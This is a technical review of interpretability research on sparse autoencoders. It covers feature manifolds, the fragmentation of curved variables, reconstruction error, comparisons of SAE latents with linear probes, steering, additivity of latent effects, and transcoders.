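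In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) first used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents that tracked position in the line, measured in characters. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges. They then averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. A reconstruction from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms.

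Such a curve is a *manifold*, a shape that can bend through many dimensions even though a few numbers, or here just one, specify any position on it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a good compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Along a single direction, either the counts would be so close together that noise would blur them, or the largest count would need an enormous activation.

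The bends also help the model compare two counts. The newline tokens carry the width of earlier lines, on a curve of their own. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other before taking the dot product that decides where they attend. On a plain circle, suppose that a count of $i$ characters is at angle $i\alpha$ and a line width of $k$ is at angle $k\alpha$. If a head first turns the count by $5\alpha$, the dot product is

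$$\cos\big((k - i - 5)\,\alpha\big)$$

The dot product is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If both numbers lay along one direction, it would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing and has no peak at the end of a line.

One such head cannot distinguish every number of remaining characters. For example, one head in the model gave similar outputs for 5 and 17. Other heads with different offsets separate these cases, and the sum of the heads' outputs forms a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes every value. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary separates most cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

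Interventions support this account. Replacing the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that part harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length disrupted those heads' attention, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline.

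The study is good evidence that sparse dictionaries are useful, but also that analysis shouldn't stop with them. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and failed. They didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the current count, or that it stores the width only at newlines. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count but didn't reveal that the count is represented along a curve. They found the right variables with the help of the dictionary's latents.

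Yet dozens of latents looked vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths. Even then, describing the computation with latents split one smooth rotation into many separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" and think the description may be true but needlessly complicated. The description in terms of curves is simpler, but finding it took a lot of work and depended on knowing which quantity to measure.

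### The cost of a circle

The number of atoms needed to represent a curved variable depends on how many can be active at once. Take a circle of radius 1 and an SAE that can use only one atom at a time. If the nearest atom is at an angle $\delta$ from the point, the best coefficient is $\cos\delta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms, the error is largest halfway between adjacent atoms, where $\delta = \pi/N$.

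| Atoms | Largest squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 14.6% |
| 16 | 3.8% |
| 32 | 0.96% |

Keeping the error below 1% everywhere takes 32 atoms. Nineteen would be enough to keep the average below 1%.

Four atoms, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly with two active at a time. For example, a point at 30° is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up". An SAE could therefore represent the circle with four latents, but an L1 penalty discourages this because, as with the blue square, a single atom pointing straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two that add up to it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that when a variable fills a sphere in its subspace, an extra atom can lower the loss even if the existing atoms already span that subspace.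 The result assumes an ideal encoder and does not apply to TopK.

They also prove how fast the number of atoms must grow. If a variable occupies a subspace of $d$ dimensions and only $k$ atoms can be active, where $k$ is less than $d$, the number of atoms is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the activation, $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between it and its reconstruction, and $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the bound. This matches the table, where going from 16 atoms to 32 cuts the squared error to about a quarter. In six dimensions with one active atom, the exponent is 5, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 32.

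The bound applies only if the variable can take every value in some region of the sphere. The character count follows a single curve through its six dimensions, so the bound does not apply to it, and ten latents with two or three active at a time reproduce it well. The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor predictor of how badly a variable will fragment.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

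Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved variable. In *capture*, the same small group of atoms reconstructs every point, as the four atoms do for the circle. In *shattering*, each atom covers its own small region, as the 32 atoms do. In *dilution*, many atoms cover overlapping regions of different sizes, and no small group reconstructs the whole.

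The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes only within a limited range of sparsity. They shattered the shapes when too few latents were active and diluted them when too many were.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined variables such as temperature, age, colour and year. All five types diluted the variables. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other end. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the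 latent is part of a temperature scale. For the year variable, some latents were active on years with the same final digit, and others covered a decade. The model itself might divide up the years in this orderly way.

Bhalla and colleagues also offer a defence of SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, the shape must still be present in the latents as a group, so the problem is to find the group. They looked for latents whose activity depended on each other, using a statistical model from physics called the Ising model:

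$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active. After allowing for all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that jointly capture a shape have positive couplings and latents that shatter it have negative ones, so strong couplings of either sign identify a group.

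In Llama, this method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. It also found a shape the researchers had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. When they compared ways of grouping latents on three known variables, the couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity worked best. The similarity of atoms' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the groups. The comparison was small, with only three latents per variable.

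This partly answers the charge that dictionaries lose curved variables. The couplings become harder to interpret when a latent responds to several variables, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

Curved variables may also explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same network. Two SAEs can divide a circle at different points and describe it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across their SAEs, but the latents' joint description of a given shape matched closely. Curved variables cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SAEs also missed most of the atoms in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, which contained no curved variables.

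### The geometry each design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of SAE can find only concepts arranged in a certain way, because its encoder limits where a latent can be active.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
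| TopK | Where its reading is among the $k$ largest | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

This explains the earlier case of three atoms in a plane, where a TopK latent could be active for the middle point alone but no ReLU latent could. But TopK fixes the number of active latents, which is a drawback when some concepts need more dimensions than others, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can adjust the number.

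Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and real activations, and report that SAEs miss concepts that violate their assumptions. They then designed an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that need curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and it found some that the other types had missed. They conclude that no single design will be best for everything. But SAEs are meant to discover a network's features, and choosing the right design requires already knowing how those features are arranged, which Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge is not yet fully known.

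Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA relaxes the assumption that each latent has a single direction. It replaces single atoms with groups of atoms, and each group spans a subspace. The encoder keeps a fixed number of groups active, and it can use several coordinates within an active group without each one counting separately toward the sparsity limit. A further penalty discourages unneeded dimensions within a group. For a circle, this removes the incentive to add a fifth atom.

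Dalili and Mahdavi compared how an ordinary SAE and SASA represent the months in Mistral 7B. They selected 77 SAE latents and 8 SASA groups that respond to the names of months. The 12 most important latents accounted for 28% of the selected latents' activity, while the top two groups accounted for 67% of the selected groups' activity. In the most important group, the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. SASA also had less feature absorption than ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral, but its reconstructions were worse in the comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets.

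A group is harder to label than a latent, because someone has to work out what its coordinates mean together. A group might also combine variables that the model represents separately, such as latitude and longitude, because they occur together. Engels and colleagues' test could detect such a combination if the variables were statistically independent, but not if they were correlated.

### Structure over time

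SAEs also treat each token separately, so shuffling the activations in the training data would not change an SAE's loss. But a text about chemistry usually stays about chemistry for many sentences, and the character count rises predictably until the line ends. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, a "chemistry" latent adds to the loss at every token where it is active, even though earlier tokens already made the subject clear.

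Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that concepts at different times are independent. Language models' activations violate that assumption. They vary along more dimensions as a text goes on, the correlations between them depend on context, and their statistics change through the text.

Their alternative, the Temporal SAE, divides each activation into a part it can predict from the preceding context and an unpredicted remainder. They report that it separates slowly changing information, such as the subject of a passage, from information specific to the current word. They also report that it identifies the boundaries between events in a story and correctly parses garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boats", which mislead the reader at first. Existing SAEs did markedly worse on all these tasks. The results are evidence that context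 improves the description of activations. Interventions on the two parts would be needed to show that the model itself keeps the predictable part separate.

### Codes that depend on magnitude

Circles and curves contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, since neither is a single direction. They are still compatible with the idea that an activation is a sum of a few parts, each in its own flat subspace. Engels and colleagues keep this idea in their version of the superposition hypothesis.

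Some networks use codes that fit it less well. Hindupur and colleagues cite the "onion" features that Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. These networks stored sequences using the magnitude of a vector as well as its direction. In a simplified version, a network stores two symbols, each either $x$ or $y$, by adding the first symbol's vector at strength 1 and the second's at strength 0.1. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the reading along $x$ is:

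| Sequence | Reading along $x$ |
|---|---|
| $y$, $y$ | 0 |
| $y$, $x$ | 0.1 |
| $x$, $y$ | 1 |
| $x$, $x$ | 1.1 |

The second symbol is $x$ when the reading along $x$ is 0.1 or 1.1, but not when it is 0 or 1. No threshold separates these cases, and the reading along $y$ adds nothing, because it is always 1.1 minus the reading along $x$. A linear probe for the second symbol therefore fails. The network can still recover it by identifying the first symbol, subtracting that symbol's vector and reading what remains. An SAE with one latent for $x$ and one for $y$ could preserve the sequence in their activation strengths, but the second symbol would depend on an activation of 0.1, which a sparsity penalty could easily reduce to zero.

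## Whether dictionary features account for behaviour

When an SAE turns a reading of 0.1 into zero, how much this matters depends on what the network does with that reading. Researchers have compared dictionaries with behaviour in four main ways. They run the model on reconstructed activations, compare latents with simpler tools for detecting a concept, try to steer the model with latents, and check whether the effects of separate latents add up. A dictionary can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

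### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE splits each activation $h$ into a reconstruction and an error, $h = \hat{h} + e$. When a researcher replaces $h$ with $\hat{h}$, the later layers no longer receive $e$, and the model usually predicts text worse, as GPT-4 did in Gao and colleagues' test. An explanation based only on latents leaves out whatever the model does with $e$.

Gao and colleagues' measurements suggested that some error would remain at any dictionary size, which would not happen if the error consisted only of rare features that the dictionary had no room for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error by fitting the matrix that best predicts $e$ from $h$. The part of the error that this matrix predicts is the *linear error*, and the rest is the *nonlinear error*. Directions missing from the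 dictionary show up as linear error. For example, suppose an SAE has atoms for the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation and none for the third. The activation (3, 2, 0.5) leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.5), which a matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts exactly.

In SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, about half of the error was linear, although the share ranged from 15% to 72%. Larger dictionaries had less linear error. In middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if the number of active latents was fixed. Large and small SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

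A poor encoder might have caused the nonlinear error, so Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for better coefficients. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They then trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The differences are small but fit the idea that part of the activation is not a sparse sum of directions. However, the nonlinear error depends partly on the original SAE's output, so it is not purely a property of the model.

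Both parts of the error affect behaviour. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. In 2024 Gurnee reported that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important. Engels and colleagues cite later experiments in which this difference disappeared when SAE errors were compared instead with changes in the direction from one real activation to another.

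### Latents compared with probes

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that combines a few of them might need less data than an ordinary probe and work better on unfamiliar text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They compared it with five standard methods that use the raw activations. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

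Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods improved classification. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on fresh examples, because picking the best of many SAE classifiers by their test scores would have overstated SAEs' performance. With plenty of training data, this procedure selected an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAEs slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, an SAE classifier did no better with mislabelled training data and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

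One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 in English, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude, by contrast, responded in several languages.

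Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers using each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text slightly outperformed ordinary classifiers on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token and 19.6% when they used the whole text, but the competing probes used only the last token in both cases. When they added a competing probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

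Google DeepMind obtained a similar result in 2025 on a task that matters in practice for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute. Partly for this reason, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

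Probes have one advantage in these comparisons, which is that they learn the concept exactly as the labels define it, whereas an SAE never sees the labels. If a model's own variable for harm differs slightly from the dataset's definition, a latent that matches the model's variable perfectly could still perform worse than a probe. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks, who has used SAE latents to study circuits, said he expected that classifiers using a few latents might not generalize much better even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the experiments test whether relying on a few sensible concepts helps a classifier, which is a question about interpretability in general.

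In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a classifier that had the true dictionary performed well on new combinations of features, which is evidence against this defence. Current SAEs also plausibly lack the right latents, since most designs missed most of the true atoms in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that either the SAE had failed to find the right concepts or the model had no single concept of harmful intent. The team member had also become more sceptical for other reasons, including failed attempts at unlearning, missing features and absorption.

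### Supposed reasoning features

A latent can also do well as a detector for the wrong reason. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes an SAE more likely to represent the words than the reasoning. They describe an activation during reasoning as

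$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that accompanies most reasoning, such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ is spread over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. It represents the many ways of wording and organizing the same reasoning. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two parts. Ma and colleagues assume that the dictionary contains exactly these directions, so any loss must come from the L1 penalty.

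If $a$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, shrinkage by $\lambda/2$ lowers the cue's coefficient from 1 to 0.8. If $b$ is also 1 and there are 100 other directions, a typical coefficient for each of them is only about 0.1. Most of these are smaller than $\lambda/2$, which is 0.2, and disappear. The theorem states that the average share of the squared length of $bg$ that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

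In this example, $u$ is 2, so at most 5.4% survives, compared with 64% for the cue. With 400 directions, $u$ is 4 and the limit is below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

The conclusion assumes that reasoning is variation spread thinly over many directions. If a model had a separate variable for "an earlier step was wrong", for example, that variable could be as strong and sparse as the cue, and the theorem would not apply. Ma and colleagues call their theoretical model simplified and present it as motivation for their experiments.

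In those experiments, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most strongly activated each latent into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the latents. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer did. No latent met all of the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. In a small trial, steering with the latents made little difference to benchmark scores.

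The criteria require a single latent to stay active however the reasoning is worded, so they would miss reasoning that a model represents through several latents together. A latent that responds to "wait" might also help the model reconsider an answer, since the word often comes just before a correction. The experiments are good evidence that the usual way of selecting reasoning features mostly finds features that respond to words accompanying reasoning, but they do not show that SAEs contain no features the model uses to reason.

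### Steering a model with latents

Steering tests whether a latent can change a model's behaviour, since a latent can detect a concept without having any such effect. The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose subtitle includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". It includes a prompt for a language model to work a given concept into its answer to an instruction, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition. This is harder to satisfy than a test that only counts a keyword.

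In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs performed almost as well on AxBench as its LoRA reference, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the model's weights. The parts of their procedure that use only interpretability also found latents whose effects matched their labels surprisingly well, so the original result may have been due partly to poor labels and poor choices of latent. However, the best results relied on supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make less necessary.

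A latent that responds to a concept may have little influence on whether the model mentions it, so how researchers choose latents matters. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues distinguishes "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text, from "output features", which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. A label based on the text that activates a latent describes only what the latent responds to.

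Other attempts to control models with latents have had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which, when labelled data were scarce, ablating latents was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming). In another study they cite, suppressing latents was worse than the alternatives at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

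Steering also works best if a latent has the same effect wherever it is active. Its atom always points in the same direction, but later layers can turn the same change into different outputs. Hoang and colleagues measured how consistent latents' effects are in Gemma 2 2B by removing one latent at a time from the reconstruction, in up to 64 contexts per latent, and recording how the logits of all next tokens changed. A latent with a consistent effect would change the logits in roughly the same direction every time.

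The researchers compared two kinds of latent. *Value-like* latents represent fixed information, such as the country a city is in. *Pointer-like* latents support an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as finding an earlier copy of a phrase and repeating the word that followed it. To find pointer-like latents, they looked for ones active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across many different prompts.

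These latents clearly affected the model's performance. In one task, each prompt assigned labels to sets of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine pointer-like latents of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity reduced it to 93.6% on average. But few pointer-like latents had a consistent effect on the logits. The researchers made 239 selections across four tasks and three SAEs, counting a latent once for each task in which it was selected. Of these, 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for, 74 had diffuse effects, and only three consistently pushed the output in one direction.

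A latent involved in copying may need to help produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it cannot always favour the same word. It can therefore be an important part of a mechanism and still be a poor choice for steering with a fixed vector. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few dimensions (14–36% of those with enough data, depending on the SAE), but no more than 1.2% had a single consistent direction. The exact shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs, and the study covers only one layer of one model.

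### Whether separate effects add up

A latent's effect can also depend on which other latents are active. The decoder adds up atoms, so a latent's contribution to the reconstruction does not depend on the others, but the layers that follow are nonlinear. Suppose they compute an AND gate, which outputs 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one lowers the output by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, although the separate effects add up to 2. With an OR gate, removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

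Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far a model departs from additivity. They keep or remove different combinations of latents, record the model's behaviour each time, and fit a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

An additive model predicts the measured behaviour $g(S)$ as $\theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$, where $S$ is the set of latents kept, $\theta_i$ is the effect of latent $i$, and $\theta_0$ is a constant. The *additivity residual* is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best such model cannot explain. For the AND gate, the best fit has $\theta_0 = -0.25$ and an effect of 0.5 for each feature.

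| Features kept | Actual output | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only A | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the output is 0.1875, so the additive formula explains two thirds of it, even though the output depends entirely on both features being present. Adding a term for the pair would remove the error.

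The experiments covered six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and recalling facts, in each of three models. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active latents and ran 384 combinations of them, using 256 to fit the formula and the other 128 to test it. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Many residuals were small, with a median of 0.022 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B.

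They then replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same subspace. The residual for agreement in Mistral rose to 0.120, and the SAE's latents had a lower residual than the mixtures in all 18 cases. This is some of the better evidence that SAE directions suit the later computation, because the SAE's training did not reward additive effects on behaviour. But random mixtures are a weaker comparison than the model's own neurons would be.

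The additive formula also ranked new combinations of latents accurately by their effect, with an average correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual ranks. Adding terms for pairs raised this to 0.996. These results do not mean that a researcher can ablate latents one at a time and add up the effects, because the fit averages each latent's effect over many combinations. For example, it gives each input of the AND gate an effect of 0.5, but removing one input from the full pair lowers the output by 1.

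The effects of steering were less additive. Ma, Mei and Sala tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. The additive formula's rank correlation was 0.587. Adding terms for pairs of directions raised it to 0.779 but still left 39% of the variance unexplained. One likely reason is that steering makes larger or less natural changes to the activations. In the earlier experiments, removing only half of each latent's contribution usually made the effects more additive.

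Modelling pairs is practical for 16 latents, which form 120 pairs, but a token with 300 active latents has 44,850. Better reconstruction would not necessarily help. Among six SAEs for the same layer, reconstruction error was a poor predictor of how often the additive formula misjudged whether a combination would raise or lower the measured behaviour.

*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) describes another way combinations can fail, caused by overlap between atoms. Adding several atoms to an activation creates small false readings on latents that should be off. Positive and negative readings would average out, but ReLU removes the negative ones. If the readings are normally distributed around zero, their average after ReLU is about 0.4 times their standard deviation. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, where the standard deviation was about 0.16, each inactive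 latent would falsely read about 0.06 on average.

Zhou argues that this drift grows as a researcher combines more features, until false activations become unavoidable. Related features, such as a colour and a shape that often occur together, should reach this point sooner. Zhou reports the same trend for features from CLEVR, a set of images of simple coloured objects. But the theory assumes randomly oriented atoms, and the step from drift in single latents to a general collapse is heuristic. Many SAEs also use thresholds to remove weak readings, and ReLU does not make a reading more likely to exceed a positive threshold. The argument is a reason for caution in steering with many latents at once, but it does not establish a limit for real language models.

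### Discovering unknown concepts

All these tests start with a concept or behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody thought to look for. SAEs don't need labels, and their defenders argue that they are more useful for discovering concepts than for detecting or changing known ones. The DeepMind team member who answered Marks similarly said that most of the best applications so far were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

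In a study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues used latents to find variables that they had missed with probes and patching. They then checked the mechanism by other means, so their conclusion did not depend on every latent being a variable that the model uses.

While comparing latents with probes, Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find problems in datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that the CoLA dataset labels as grammatical. Most of those sentences did look wrong. When three language models judged 1,000 examples, the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset's labels. In another dataset, a latent that seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's mainly responded to punctuation.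 The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

The researchers later found that ordinary probes could reveal both problems. In the first case, the sentences that a probe misclassified were often mislabelled. In the second, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. These examples do not show that discovery requires an SAE. However, the SAE latents did reveal the problems first, and an SAE can separate several clues that a single probe would combine.

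Other simple methods can also compete with SAEs at discovery. Marks mentions an auditing exercise in which semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative to SAE-based methods. Another researcher in the discussion compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can reveal useful patterns without finding the "true" groups. That researcher thinks it is still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that are easier to set up or need no access to a model's internals. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, are another alternative that reads activations without a dictionary.

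Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in controlling a known variable when no labelled data isolate it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, a researcher cannot easily train a probe for gender alone. But a person can read the labels of the latents that the classifier uses and remove the ones about gender. This worked in an earlier study by Marks and others, although deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method will work on harder cases. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since researchers willing to put that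 much effort into interpretability could also create the missing data.

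## Decomposing the computation instead of the activations

Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that activations alone lack information about the model's computation, and several methods now supply some of it. The methods that change dictionary learning least train the dictionary on its effect on the model's output. Others train sparse networks to imitate whole layers, and the most radical decompose the weights.

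### Training on the effect on the output

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use the model's behaviour only to choose between latents. They train a Matryoshka SAE to reconstruct activations as usual, then score the latents in its smallest dictionary by

$$|z_j\,(g \cdot d_j)|$$

Here $z_j$ is the activity of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its atom, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to the activation. The score estimates how much the prediction error would change without the latent. Martin-Linares and Ling keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, copy their encoder directions into a new SAE and train again. On Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were kept in both of the last two of seven rounds, and SAEs built around them did better on several SAEBench measures. But every round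 trains the SAE to reconstruct activations, so the method can only select from latents that this training has produced.

End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and others introduced in 2024, change the training target itself. During training, the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ replaces the activation $h$, and the rest of the model runs on it. The loss is

$$L = D\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(\hat{h})\big) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

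where $f$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token and $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The SAE can now ignore anything in the activation that does not affect the output. In a case that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction in which the activations varied a lot. An end-to-end SAE, with an extra term for reconstructing later activations, had two. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output after the first token, so the ordinary SAE had spent hundreds of latents on something the model hardly used.

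Training on the output alone doesn't constrain an SAE enough, though. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs trained this way learned different latents from different seeds, and their reconstructions led to the same predictions through different calculations in the later layers. The extra term for later activations discourages these differences in calculation.

Jacobian SAEs, from Farnik and others in 2025, add information about a single MLP layer. They consist of one SAE for the layer's input and one for its output. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, each measuring how much an output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. The loss penalizes the size of these entries, so training favours latents with few connections. Farnik and others found sparser connections in trained language models than in randomized ones, which counts in the method's favour because the usual interpretability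 scores had failed to distinguish the two.

### Transcoders and fixed connection weights

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. It receives the layer's input $x$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The equations are almost those of an SAE, but the target is the layer's output. A latent's encoder direction is therefore applied to the layer's input, while its atom contributes to the reconstruction of the layer's output.

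This makes the connections between latents much simpler. Suppose latent $i$ in an early layer has activity $z_i$ and atom $d_i$. It adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Latent $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_j$, so the direct contribution of latent $i$ to its reading is

$$z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product of $d_i$ and $e_j$ is a fixed connection weight that a researcher can calculate without running the model. If $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $e_j$ is (2, 1), the weight is 2, so latent $i$ adds 6 to the reading when its activity is 3 and adds 1 when its activity is 0.5. With SAEs before and after a real MLP layer, the connection has no fixed weight, because the effect passes through the layer's neurons and depends on which of them are active.

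Shi and colleagues list limits of the calculation. It treats attention patterns as constants. It gives only one contribution to latent $j$, and whether the latent becomes active depends on all the others and on its threshold. It also describes the transcoder, so it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the model accurately. Published results on that accuracy conflict. Dunefsky and others found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project found them worse than SAEs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict.

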